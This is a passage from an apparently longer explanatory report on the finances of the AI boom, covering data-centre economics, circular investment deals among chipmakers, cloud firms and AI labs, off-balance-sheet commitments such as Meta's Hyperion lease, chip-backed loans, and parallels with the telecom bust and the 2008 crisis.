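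By Bank of Italy economists' figures, a single $4.5 million rack of chips needs to bring in about $1.4 million a year to cover its running costs and earn a 10 percent return, and at 2025 prices it rented for at least $6.6 million a year. Rents could therefore fall by three-quarters and the owner of a fully rented rack would still earn that return.

This makes the tenants, the AI labs, the main risk. The whole chain supports itself if a lab pays its rent from customer revenue, but if the lab pays with investors' money, the data centre looks profitable only as long as investors keep funding the lab.

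### Trillions by 2030

Bernstein and Cummings estimated in September 2026 that hyperscalers need $13 trillion to $18 trillion of revenue over ten years to justify their AI spending. They acknowledge that the estimate depends on assumptions about discount rates, taxes and how fast equipment wears out.

In October they compared it with several independent estimates collected by Callum Williams of *The Economist*. Those estimates were close together, at $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion a year in extra AI revenue that firms need by 2030. That is about five to six times even a generous count of what the firms earn from AI now. If OpenAI hit its target of $350 billion of revenue in 2030, it would supply at most 15 percent of the extra revenue needed.

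The analysts all start from much the same spending forecasts, so the agreement between their estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. If the companies built less, they would need less revenue. Still, the revenue they need is large enough to compare with the forecast productivity gains. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so the suppliers need to collect 2 to 2.5 percent of it. If AI raised productivity by 0.7 percent, as Acemoglu estimated for a whole decade, the entire gain would be worth about $0.8 trillion a year. At 0.6 percentage points a year, the top of the OECD's range, four years of gains would be worth $2.9 trillion a year, and the suppliers would have to capture nearly all of it.

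That comparison is too harsh in one respect, because some AI revenue doesn't require a productivity gain. A company may move its advertising from television to a chatbot, or a family may pay for AI as entertainment. Even so, anyone who accepts the cautious productivity forecasts should doubt that the investment will pay off by 2030. Cummings expects AI to eventually produce trillions of dollars of profit, but not soon enough to justify the current pace of spending.

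### What the spending implies about productivity

Jessica Wachter of the Wharton School and Jonathan Wachter of the investment firm Point72 write that the five big spenders risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their investment. Working backward from the spending, they estimate that AI must become about 2.7 times as productive to justify it.

The calculation is short. The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022. If equipment lasts four years, a quarter of it needs replacing each year, so $155 billion would maintain a stock of $620 billion. In the model, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to the productivity of the AI industry. If productivity rises by a factor g, the companies have to enlarge their stock by the same factor and then maintain it. From 2024 to 2027 that costs:

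620 × (0.25 + (g − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × g)

The three terms are, in order, the cost of replacing a year's wear on the old stock, of expanding the stock, and of replacing three years' wear on the larger stock. Actual and expected spending over the four years totals $2,452 billion, which gives a g of 2.69.

The 15 percent required return that the economists use elsewhere in the model cancels out, so it does not affect the 2.7. The result is also not very sensitive to the life of the equipment. With a five-year life, g would be about 2.5. If spending in 2027 matched spending in 2026, g would be about 2.4.

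The 2.7-fold rise applies only to the AI industry, which makes up around 3 percent of output in the model before the boom. It therefore adds about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030, or somewhat more than 1 point a year. That is well above the OECD's range for productivity growth and a little below Goldman Sachs's forecast. The model also has scenarios with one or two further booms, which add up to 58 points by 2030, but the economists simply assume a 50 percent chance of each boom.

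The method assumes that managers expect to earn just enough to cover their costs, including investors' returns. It therefore measures what they must believe but can't show that they are right. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this limit and give two reasons the managers may be wrong. The investment may be a bubble, or the companies may be racing for a market that only a few can win, with each building as though it will be one of the winners.

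In the same calculation for each company alone, productivity has to double to justify Amazon's spending and rise about sixfold to justify Oracle's. The warning about bankruptcy seems too strong for Amazon, which has a large retail and cloud business that could absorb a mistake, but it is more plausible for Oracle.

### Growth, scarcity and the slowdown of late 2026

To grow five- or sixfold between 2026 and 2030, AI revenue would have to rise by 50 to 57 percent a year. The labs have been growing much faster. OpenAI's revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13 billion in 2025, and it expects about $35 billion in 2026. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year.

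Customers also want more computing than suppliers can provide. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on computing bought under short-term agreements, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. Buyers wouldn't pay that premium if data centres stood empty. In the late 1990s, by contrast, telecoms companies built more fibre-optic networks than customers needed. Many of those companies were also heavily in debt, whereas profitable companies are paying for much of the AI boom.

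Yet a shortage of computing capacity is a poor guide to demand several years ahead. The labs cause part of the shortage by using investors' money to rent computers for training models. The shortage also pushes them to sign long contracts, and they will owe the money even if there is a glut by the time the data centres open.

Growth showed signs of slowing by late 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent, or $5.4 billion, in the third quarter, after growing 144 percent, or about $7 billion, in the second. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the two quarters. Bernstein and Cummings report that some businesses were cutting their AI spending or switching to cheap open-weight models.

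OpenAI's slowdown came later and was sharper. Its annualised revenue, usually the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year, was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's internal expectations, Forlini reported. OpenAI said that it was still in the early stages and that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter. These figures could be too high or too low, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it calculates them. In October it reported annualised revenue $20 billion lower than the figure it had given investors a month before, according to Landymore.

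Two flat months are too few to establish a trend, and they followed a quarter of very fast growth. But a long pause in growth would strain OpenAI's finances. It has told investors to expect about $105 billion of revenue in 2027, more than twice November's rate, and even then it plans to burn $40 billion. If revenue stayed at $50 billion a year and OpenAI kept to its spending plans, it would burn about $95 billion in 2027, nearly three-quarters of the money on its balance sheet. It would almost certainly cut its spending first, and the largest bills it could cut are those from Oracle and its other computing suppliers.

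## How do AI suppliers depend on one another for money?

If OpenAI cut its spending, some of the firms that lost sales would also be its shareholders. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have all invested in OpenAI, which relies on them for chips or computing. This circular financing usually commits the customer to years of purchases from the firm that funded it (Capacity, 2026). The funding can help a sound customer grow faster, but it can also let an unsound one keep buying long after its own revenue would have run out.

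### Ten billion dollars out and back

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI lab, and the lab spends all of it on chips that cost the chipmaker $4 billion to make. (The figures are invented and ignore tax.) The chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue. The table shows the chipmaker's cash and profit while the lab is in business and after it fails.

| Event | Chipmaker's cash | Chipmaker's profit | Value of its stake |
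|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a stake in the lab | −$10 billion | 0 | $10 billion |
| Makes the chips and sells them to the lab | +$6 billion | +$6 billion | $10 billion |
| Total before the failure | −$4 billion | +$6 billion | $10 billion |
| The lab fails | 0 | −$10 billion | 0 |
| Total after the failure | −$4 billion | −$4 billion | 0 |

Before the failure, the chipmaker has a $6 billion profit and a $10 billion stake, but $4 billion less cash than it started with. In effect it has swapped chips that cost it $4 billion for part of the lab, which is a bargain if the lab prospers. If the lab fails, the chipmaker has to write off the stake, losing more than it made on the chips.

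The chip supplier also loses a customer. If it had expected to sell the lab another $10 billion of chips the next year, it loses a further $6 billion of profit, and it may already have ordered the parts. If it had been only an investor or only a supplier, it would have lost either the stake or the orders, but not both.

In real deals, the amount a supplier invests rarely equals the sales it gets in return. New Street Research estimated that every $10 billion Nvidia invests in OpenAI leads to about $35 billion of chip purchases or lease payments, according to *The Hidden Risk in AI's Circular Financing Ecosystem*, an essay by the research analyst Gregory Blotnick. On that estimate, Nvidia's money covers less than a third of the bill, and the rest has to come from OpenAI's customers, other investors and lenders. So Nvidia is not simply buying its own chips, but $35 billion of its sales would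 depend on a customer that needed its $10 billion investment.

### Shares, loans, guarantees and promises

The chipmaker AMD reversed the usual deal by giving its customer OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a fixed, nominal price. In return, OpenAI committed to install AMD chips that draw 6 gigawatts of electricity by 2030, a purchase that Blotnick puts at $90 billion. If AMD's shares traded at $200, for example, the warrants would be worth $32 billion, equivalent to a discount of about 36 percent on the chips. AMD's other shareholders pay for the discount because each of them ends up owning a smaller part of the company.

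A supplier can also let its customer pay over time. In 2025 Nvidia struck a $20 billion lease-to-own deal for chips with Elon Musk's xAI, according to Global Finance's *AI's Financial Circle Game*. Part of the money came from a separate company set up for the deal, in which Nvidia had also invested. Unlike a shareholder, a supplier that lends or leases has a right to regular payments and a claim on the equipment if the payments stop.

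With a payment guarantee, the supplier pays nothing upfront but promises to pay a lender or landlord if the customer doesn't. If a lender would charge a lab with no credit rating 11 percent interest, but only 6 percent if Nvidia guarantees the loan (illustrative rates), the guarantee saves the lab $500 million a year on a $10 billion loan. Nvidia has to pay if the lab runs short of money, which is most likely when demand for AI is weak and Nvidia's own sales are falling.

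Chipmakers also guarantee the resale value of their chips so that lenders will accept the chips as collateral. The Fed's *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 describes this practice as frequent, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The chipmakers often own shares in the borrowers too, so they could lose far more in a downturn than one would expect from the debts on their balance sheets. Nvidia can itself cause the losses these guarantees cover, because each better chip it releases lowers the value of older ones.

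Cloud companies can pay for part of a stake in an AI lab with cloud credits, which entitle the lab to a certain amount of computing. A credit for $1 billion of computing may cost the cloud company much less than $1 billion to provide, and the lab can spend it only with that company.

In the last kind of arrangement, a lab or hyperscaler agrees to rent a data centre for years, and the builder borrows against the rent. In March 2026 economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, described a common version in which a hyperscaler and its partners set up a separate company to own the data centre. The hyperscaler takes a minority stake, signs a long lease and sometimes adds a guarantee, and the new company borrows from outside investors. Oracle's $300 billion contract with OpenAI has a similar effect, because Oracle is raising money to build data centres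 that OpenAI has promised to use.

Two AI suppliers can have several financial ties at once. Nvidia sells chips to CoreWeave, rents computers from it, and owned about 5 percent of it in January 2026. CoreWeave borrows against the chips. OpenAI is one of CoreWeave's main customers and held a stake in it worth about $350 million.

### What the firms announced and what they paid

The table lists the main deals. Most of the 2025 figures come from Global Finance and Blotnick. DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026) treats Microsoft's early investment in OpenAI as the model for the other deals.

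| Deal | Date | Announced size | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft invests in OpenAI, which rents its cloud | January 2023 | $10 billion | OpenAI paid Microsoft $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026 |
| Amazon and Alphabet invest in Anthropic, which rents their clouds | From 2023 | Billions of dollars | Both still hold stakes, and Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026 |
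| Nvidia plans to invest in OpenAI, which would buy its systems | September 2025 | Up to $100 billion | Never became a binding commitment |
| Oracle sells computing to OpenAI | September 2025 | $300 billion over five years | Oracle began a $50 billion financing programme in February 2026 |
| AMD gives OpenAI warrants, and OpenAI buys its chips | October 2025 | 160 million shares; $90 billion of chips | OpenAI has until 2030 to install the chips |
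| CoreWeave sells computing to OpenAI | 2025 | $22.4 billion | CoreWeave's shares fell 12 percent on 4 December 2026, on news that OpenAI's revenue had stalled |
| Amazon sells computing to OpenAI | November 2025 | $38 billion | Amazon also joined OpenAI's February 2026 funding round |
| Microsoft and Nvidia invest in Anthropic, which buys their computing and chips | November 2025 | $15 billion invested; $30 billion of purchases | Nvidia still held a stake in November 2026 |
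| Nvidia guarantees payments for OpenAI's Ohio data centre | August 2026 | Up to $105 billion | Nvidia had paid nothing by 25 October 2026 |

Adding up the announced deals would be a mistake because some are investments, some are purchases, and some may never happen. For example, the $300 billion is a customer's promise to pay over five years, while the $10 billion from Microsoft was an investment.

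Nvidia's dealings with OpenAI show that an announced investment may not be a firm commitment. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion over several years. Two months later it warned in its quarterly report that there was "no assurance" of a final agreement. By February 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was calling the figure "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). Nvidia did invest in OpenAI that month, as part of a $110 billion funding round.

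In July, Nvidia was in talks to guarantee as much as $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease a data centre in Ohio. Patrizio's *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (2026) reported that the figure was below $120 billion by 21 August. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that Nvidia's guarantees for all its partners are capped at $118 billion, including up to $105 billion related to OpenAI. Nvidia's obligation grows as builders complete the projects.

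Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November that the company's loan guarantee starts only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). In return, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment on the site. If OpenAI never finds the financing, Nvidia owes nothing, but the data centre doesn't get built and Nvidia doesn't sell the chips for it.

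Nvidia has also sought outside lenders for its customers, who it said were struggling to get loans for chips and data centres. In August 2026 Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR announced a plan to raise $500 billion to lend to them. The $500 billion was only a target, because the firms had signed only memorandums of understanding, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments*. The plan still suggests that some of these customers lack reliable income, since companies with reliable income rarely need a supplier to find them a lender.

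### Profits on paper

A company that owns part of a lab can report a profit without selling any of its stake. In the earlier example, the chipmaker paid $10 billion for its stake. If new investors buy shares in the lab a year later at twice the price, that stake is worth $20 billion and the chipmaker can report a gain of $10 billion, more than it earned on the chips. If the lab then fails, the chipmaker reports a $20 billion loss, though it invested only $10 billion.

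US accounting rules generally make companies revalue small stakes in other firms. They revalue shares in an unlisted firm when the firm sells similar shares at a different price, and they use the market price for listed shares. In November 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets monetary policy for the euro area, published an analysis of AI's finances by Puga and five colleagues (2026), *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability*. A footnote attributes "other income" at Alphabet and Amazon to revaluing their stakes in Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. The footnote also mentions Nvidia's stakes in CoreWeave, OpenAI and Anthropic.

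"Other income" is separate from operating profit, which comes from the company's ordinary business. An investor who looks only at Amazon's net profit may mistake a rise in Anthropic's value for a better year in retail or cloud computing. Operating profit excludes that gain but includes the profit on computing that Amazon sells to Anthropic, so a successful lab can raise its investor's reported profits in two ways.

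An existing shareholder that buys more shares in a new funding round also helps set the price at which it values the shares it already has. Outside investors in the same round are the main check on that price. The stock market now sets Anthropic's share price, so its owners' gains and losses will follow daily changes in that price.

### How much demand comes from outside?

Puga and colleagues worry mainly about how circular financing affects expected revenue. When a chipmaker pays for its customer's purchases, both the chipmaker and the cloud company can expect higher sales, but part of that demand comes from the chipmaker's own spending. For example, a lab might use $10 billion from a chipmaker to rent computers from a cloud company, which then spends $8 billion of it on the chipmaker's chips. The two suppliers would correctly report $18 billion of revenue between them, even though nobody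 outside the three companies had paid for anything.

In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić warned that circular financing has made it difficult to judge "intrinsic demand", meaning the demand that would exist without the suppliers' help. Company accounts don't report it, because they don't separate what a lab spends from investors' money and what it spends from subscribers' money.

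Microsoft reported $24.1 billion of sales to OpenAI in the year to June 2026. Outside estimates cited by IEEE ComSoc put those sales at 50 to 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue. That implies total AI revenue of roughly $34 billion to $48 billion, with $10 billion to $24 billion coming from all other customers.

OpenAI's customers also paid for part of the $24.1 billion. OpenAI expects about $35 billion of revenue and a cash burn of $45 billion in 2026, so customers would cover roughly 44 percent of its spending. If the same share applied to its Microsoft bill, about $11 billion came from customers and $13 billion from investors. This split is rough because the bill and the forecast cover periods that only partly overlap. Many of OpenAI's investors don't sell it chips or computing, so the $13 billion is better understood as money that would stop if investors lost interest than as suppliers'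 own money returning to them.

Anthropic has signed the same kinds of deal, but it lost only three cents for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Its customers were therefore paying for nearly all the computing it bought from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which is strong evidence of outside demand. But some of those customers are start-ups that also depend on investors' money, and AI companies received about half of all US venture capital in the first seven months of 2025.

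### The case for supplier finance

A flour mill might lend a bakery the money for a second oven on condition that the bakery buys the mill's flour. The bakery's demand for flour is real as long as people eat the bread. Carmakers have lent to car buyers for about a century, and such lending is common wherever equipment is expensive and takes years to pay for itself.

A chipmaker can also see things a bank can't, such as whether a lab has its computers running and what it is asking for next. Bryan Routledge, a finance professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Global Finance that suppliers may be better placed than most investors to fund AI companies because they understand the technology. Jan Frederik Slijkerman, an analyst at the Dutch bank ING, told DW that the arrangements make strategic sense and he sees no industry-wide risk in them. Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global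 Investments, thinks the biggest suppliers' strong finances limit the danger in the near term, and worries more about rising interest rates.

A supplier also risks less than an outside investor. Suppose the stake in the earlier example would be worth $20 billion if the lab succeeded and nothing if it failed. An outside investor who pays $10 billion for it breaks even if the chance of success is 50 percent. The chipmaker spent only $4 billion making the chips, so it breaks even at 20 percent. It can therefore afford to back promising labs that cautious investors would refuse, but also bad ones.

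This advantage disappears when chips are scarce. If another buyer would have paid $10 billion in cash for the same chips, the chipmaker has given up $10 billion and needs the same 50 percent as anyone else. Blotnick asks why chip sellers would keep subsidising buyers if demand were as endless as they say. They may want to keep rivals out, and Nvidia did get a promise of exclusive use in Ohio. Nvidia may also be less sure about demand years from now, when the data centres it is guaranteeing will open, than it is during today's shortage.

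The main deals are public, though their terms are less so. Routledge points out that anyone who buys Microsoft shares knows that they include a small stake in OpenAI. The ECB calls AI financing opaque because the firms own parts of one another and have promised to buy from and fund one another. Fed Governor Michael Barr warned that a sell-off could be worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*.

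### The telecom suppliers of 2000

Around 2000, makers of telephone and internet equipment lent heavily to their own customers. Many of these were new American phone companies that competed with the established local ones and needed switches and cables before they had many subscribers. By Blotnick's figures, Lucent committed $8.1 billion in customer financing, Nortel extended $3.1 billion and Cisco promised $2.4 billion. The loans increased sales, and investors paid more for the manufacturers' shares. In March 2000 Cisco was briefly the most valuable company in the world.

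The new phone companies never earned enough to repay the loans, and 47 of them went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003. The manufacturers wrote off billions of dollars of loans while their orders were collapsing, as happens to the chipmaker in the example when its lab fails. Cisco's shares fell by more than 89 percent.

Today's largest suppliers are much better able to absorb such losses. Nvidia made a net profit of $64.9 billion in the quarter to October 2026, so paying the full $118 billion under its guarantees would take less than two quarters' profit. Data centres are also short of capacity, whereas most of the fibre-optic cable laid during the telecom boom went unused. Some of that boom was also fraudulent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, charged Lucent with misstating $1.148 billion of revenue, partly through side agreements that gave customers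 hidden rights to return equipment. Nothing comparable has come to light in the large AI deals.

The telecom manufacturers mostly lent money to phone companies, and a company that missed a payment was in default. Much of the direct funding for AI labs has instead come from selling shares, and a lab can go for years without paying its shareholders. That makes a sudden collapse less likely, but if a lab fails, its shareholders are repaid last and would probably get nothing, while a lender might recover something. The labs' long contracts are more like the old loans, because the labs owe the payments whether or not they are earning enough.

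The AI suppliers are more exposed in one respect, because much of their revenue comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, while the telecom manufacturers' loans were spread over dozens of small phone companies. By outside estimates, OpenAI alone accounts for at least half of Microsoft's AI sales. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota who studies financial bubbles, told Global Finance that Nvidia would survive a disappointment, but its value might drop severely "as their order book collapses".

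## Who has lent the money, and where is the debt?

Suppliers fund only part of the AI boom. Bond investors, insurers, private lending funds and banks now provide much of the rest. Some of this debt appears in the accounts of Amazon, Meta and other large companies. Separate companies that own data centres owe another part. Lenders trust these companies because a large company has promised to pay rent or cover losses.

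### From profits to borrowing

Companies such as Meta, Google and Microsoft traditionally paid for their data centres directly, according to Fortune (2025), but that has changed quickly. Lichtenberg, citing the Fed's November report, wrote that firms issued $130 billion of debt tied to advanced computing in 2023 and more than $680 billion in 2026 as of October. Its share of new investment-grade (safer) debt outside the financial industry rose from less than 6 percent to about 31 percent. The Fed estimated that more than $1.1 trillion of public debt was outstanding, but it could not measure private loans well.

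The hyperscalers earned enough cash to keep their borrowing low until 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). By then, their planned investment exceeded the cash their businesses had generated the year before.

Some of the money comes from private credit, meaning loans that come from investment funds instead of banks and aren't publicly traded. A *Wall Street Journal* estimate from November 2025 put worldwide data-centre investment at $2.9 trillion for 2025 to 2028, with $800 billion of it from private credit. Life insurers, funds that buy high-yield bonds and business development companies (funds that lend mostly to smaller firms) hold the riskier debt.

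The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to companies involved in AI. This overstates what banks have lent for AI, because it includes exposure to large technology firms and electricity utilities as well as data-centre developers. The Fed still describes the banking system as sound.

### Meta's Hyperion data centre

Hyperion is a data-centre campus that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta moved the project into a joint venture and agreed to rent the campus. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an American investment firm, own 80 percent of the venture and Meta owns 20 percent. Meta (2025) announced that the buildings and their power, cooling and network equipment will cost about $27 billion, excluding chips. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings, and received about $3 billion.

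Blue Owl's side raised most of its money from lenders. Beignet Investor, a company that exists only for this deal, sold $27.3 billion of bonds that pay 6.58 percent a year and mature in 2049. *Louisiana Data Centers* (2026), by the research group Empower, calls this the largest corporate bond in history. The main holders include PIMCO, a bond manager owned by the German insurer Allianz, along with BlackRock and a subsidiary of the insurer Prudential Financial. Only one agency, S&P, rated the bonds, although large issues usually have several ratings. Beignet sold them privately, so it does not have to file the usual public reports.

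Meta has promised to rent the campus for four years once it is finished, after which it can extend the lease or leave. If it leaves within the first 16 years and the campus has lost too much value, Meta has promised to compensate the venture, up to about $28 billion. This guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

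A rough calculation shows why lenders wanted the guarantee. Meta could leave as early as 2033, which implies that the lease starts in 2029. If the venture repays the bonds in equal yearly payments from 2029 to 2049, it pays about $2.5 billion a year and still owes about $24 billion in 2033, after four years of rent. The guarantee is large enough to cover that balance, provided Meta can pay and the conditions for payment are met. When the guarantee expires in 2045, the venture would still owe about $8.5 billion.

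The debt is not on Meta's balance sheet because Beignet did the borrowing and Meta does not include the venture's debts in its own accounts. Under US accounting rules, Meta also does not have to record the lease as a debt until the campus comes into use. Even then, it will normally record only the rent for the period it expects to stay, which could be as short as four years. Meta would record the guarantee if it thought a payment was likely, but it said in its filing that payments "are not probable, and therefore no liability has been recorded", according to the financial newsletter *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

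The bondholders are therefore relying mostly on Meta, which can afford the guarantee, since it invested $72 billion in 2025 alone. The arrangement lets Meta leave if it needs less computing than it expected. However, many other companies would probably need less at the same time, so the campus would be worth less and Meta would owe more under the guarantee. The local utility is also building three gas power plants for Hyperion, which Meta has agreed to pay for over 15 years. Empower warns that some of the cost could fall on Louisiana households if Meta leaves early.

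### Counting the promises

Hyperion involves two of the three main kinds of off-balance-sheet commitment, which are binding promises of future payment that accounting rules do not yet count as debt. One kind is a lease that has not yet begun. If a company agrees to rent an unfinished building for ten years at $100 million a year, it has promised $1 billion that its reported debt leaves out. Another is a take-or-pay contract, under which a company that orders $5 billion of electricity and uses only $3 billion of it still pays $5 billion. The third kind is a residual value guarantee. If a company promises that a data centre will be worth $20 billion and it turns out to be worth $14 billion, the company pays the owner $6 billion.

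In November 2026 the Fed and the ECB published totals within days of each other.

| | Federal Reserve | European Central Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Total, mid-2026 | More than $3 trillion | More than $4 trillion |
| Firms | Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | The same seven and Anthropic |
| What it counts | Leases not yet begun (over $1 trillion); take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees (over $2 trillion) | Total off-balance-sheet commitments in company filings |

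Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments probably account for much of the difference, although that figure is for the third quarter and the ECB's total is for the second. The two central banks also used different methods, as Lichtenberg notes, so the rest of the difference may come from what each counted as a commitment.

Neither total can be compared directly with ordinary debt. The seven firms in the Fed's count had more than $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets, but their off-balance-sheet figures add up payments due over many years at face value. For example, payments of $1 billion a year for 20 years count as $20 billion, though at an interest rate of 6 percent they are worth about $11.5 billion today.

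The total also includes some money more than once, as the suppliers' revenue does. If a cloud company will use a lab's payments to buy chips it has already ordered, the total can include both the lab's promise to pay the cloud company and the cloud company's promise to pay for the chips.

Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the Fed's total from the seven firms' filings and got $3.18 trillion.

| Type of commitment | Amount | Largest share |
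|---|---|---|
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | Alphabet, $707 billion |
| Leases not yet begun | $1.14 trillion | Microsoft, $329 billion |
| Guarantees for other companies | $115 billion | Alphabet, $51 billion |

Most of the total is therefore the firms' own rent and orders. Some of it has little to do with AI, since Alphabet's contracts include content as well as supplies and energy. Nvidia's $279 billion of orders should mostly turn into chips it can sell, as long as customers keep buying. Guarantees were only about 4 percent of the total, or 7 percent after Nvidia signed its guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio data centre in August.

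Guarantees matter more than their size suggests because they let weaker companies borrow. In Louisiana, the data-centre developer Hut 8 signed a 15-year, $7 billion lease with Anthropic and Fluidstack, a company that builds data centres for AI labs. Hut 8 expects to borrow 85 percent of the cost, and Google's backing was vital to persuading lenders, according to Empower.

The leases are growing quickly. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, counted $662 billion of leases that had not yet begun at the five largest US hyperscalers at the end of 2025, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). That was more than their adjusted debt. The newsletter's count six months later, $1.14 trillion, also includes Nvidia and Broadcom, but neither rents much data-centre space, so most of the increase probably comes from the original five.

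### When a loan outlasts the chips

Hyperion's buildings should last for decades, but other lenders accept AI chips as collateral, which they can seize and sell if the borrower stops paying. In May 2024, for example, Blackstone and other investment firms lent CoreWeave $7.5 billion against its chips and customer contracts.

Such a loan can last longer than the chips keep their value. Suppose a company buys $1 billion of chips that lose value evenly over their lives. It borrows $800 million toward the purchase and repays $100 million a year for eight years, plus interest.

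| End of year | Loan still owed | Value if chips last 5 years | Value if chips last 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $700 million | $800 million | $875 million |
| 2 | $600 million | $600 million | $750 million |
| 3 | $500 million | $400 million | $625 million |
| 4 | $400 million | $200 million | $500 million |
| 5 | $300 million | 0 | $375 million |

If the chips last five years, they are worth less than the outstanding loan from the third year. The lender loses nothing if the borrower keeps paying, but borrowers are most likely to default when demand for computing is weak, which is also when used chips sell for the least. A lender can keep the loan below the chips' value throughout by asking for repayment over four years, but the borrower would have to pay back $200 million a year instead of $100 million.

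Shaping Tomorrow puts the useful life of AI hardware at four to six years, which it says pushes companies towards short leases backed by residual value guarantees. Companies' own estimates differ. In early 2025, Meta lengthened the assumed life of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI was developing so fast.

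That assumption affects reported profits because companies spread the cost of equipment over its expected life, a practice called depreciation. A company that spends $100 billion on servers records a cost of about $17 billion a year if it assumes they will last six years, and about $33 billion if it assumes three. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against subprime mortgages, argued that the big technology companies were assuming lives that were too long. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

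There is also evidence that older chips still earn well. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November 2025 that customers had booked all of the company's Nvidia A100 chips, which came out in 2020. He also said that when a contract for a batch of 2022 chips ended, another customer rented them at 95 percent of the original price. CoreWeave has an interest in saying so, but customers would have no reason to rent the chips if they weren't useful.

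Old chips stay in use partly because running them costs only about 3 percent of the lowest 2025 rent, based on the Bank of Italy's figures. Once an owner has paid for a rack, it is worth running even after the rent has fallen by 90 percent. But an owner who is short of electricity may replace it sooner with newer chips that do more work with the same power.

Old chips can therefore work for many years and still be poor collateral. Intrator's examples come from a shortage, when customers will take almost any chip. A lender that seizes chips in a downturn would have to sell them when computing is plentiful. Nobody has yet seen how far their prices would fall, because the large loans against AI chips have all come during the boom.

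### The comparison with 2008

The ECB's economists compared AI debt with the mortgage boom that led to the 2008 crisis. The similarities they list include circular financing, debts kept outside company accounts, doubtful credit ratings, loans that outlast the assets they paid for, and borrowing outside the banks. The table lists the main similarities, followed by two differences.

| | Mortgage boom | AI boom |
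|---|---|---|
| Debt outside the accounts | Citigroup took $49 billion of assets back from its off-balance-sheet funds from December 2007 | Leases, contracts and guarantees with a face value above $4 trillion |
| Credit ratings | Agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later failed | Yields on hyperscalers' bonds have risen relative to those on other corporate bonds |
| Collateral | Houses, which were overpriced but lasted | Buildings that last and chips that may not |
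| Lenders outside the banks | Investment funds that bought mortgage securities | Private credit funds, insurers and bond funds |
| Main borrowers | Households, many with poor credit | Very profitable companies, and some weak ones |
| How lenders could withdraw | By refusing to renew loans every few months | Bondholders must wait or sell to someone else |

The last row matters most for how quickly trouble could spread. Citigroup's funds borrowed for a few months at a time to buy mortgage securities that would take years to pay off. In 2007 lenders refused to renew the loans, and the bank stepped in to avoid forced sales. Hyperion's bondholders cannot demand their money back early if AI disappoints. In the ECB's bad scenario, technology companies would instead "gradually" recognise the debt on their balance sheets, and their credit ratings would suffer.

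Private credit is less secure in this respect because some funds let investors ask for their money back. Blue Owl sold $1.4 billion of assets in early 2026 to repay investors who wanted to leave some of its funds. In November the Fed reported that business development companies were still limiting withdrawals, according to 樊. Those limits prevent a rush to sell loans, but investors who need their savings have to wait.

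The largest borrowers are also far stronger than subprime households were. The hyperscalers' other businesses bring in enough cash that they could cancel future orders long before missing a payment. This is the best reason to doubt that AI will cause another crisis like 2008. It applies less to Oracle, CoreWeave and OpenAI, which need AI revenue to keep growing to cover their debts and leases. Nvidia and Alphabet would also bear some of the weaker companies' losses through the guarantees they have given.

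US private credit is smaller relative to GDP than subprime mortgages were before the 2008 crisis. The ECB put it at about $1.4 trillion at the end of 2024, or 4.7 percent of GDP, according to the Catalan newspaper Ara, and only part of that has gone to AI. Subprime mortgages came to roughly $1.3 trillion in 2007, or about 9 percent of GDP. But the 2008 crisis was so severe because banks had borrowed heavily to buy securities backed by those mortgages and stopped lending to one another when they could not tell which of them would fail, rather than because of direct losses on the loans.

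## Why would firms invest too much?

The companies building AI data centres may be spending too much as a group, even though they know their technology and customers well. Each can be right to build, given what its rivals are building, even if together they build more than the market will repay. This differs from the mortgage boom, when lenders often knew little about the households they were lending to.

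### A prize that does not grow

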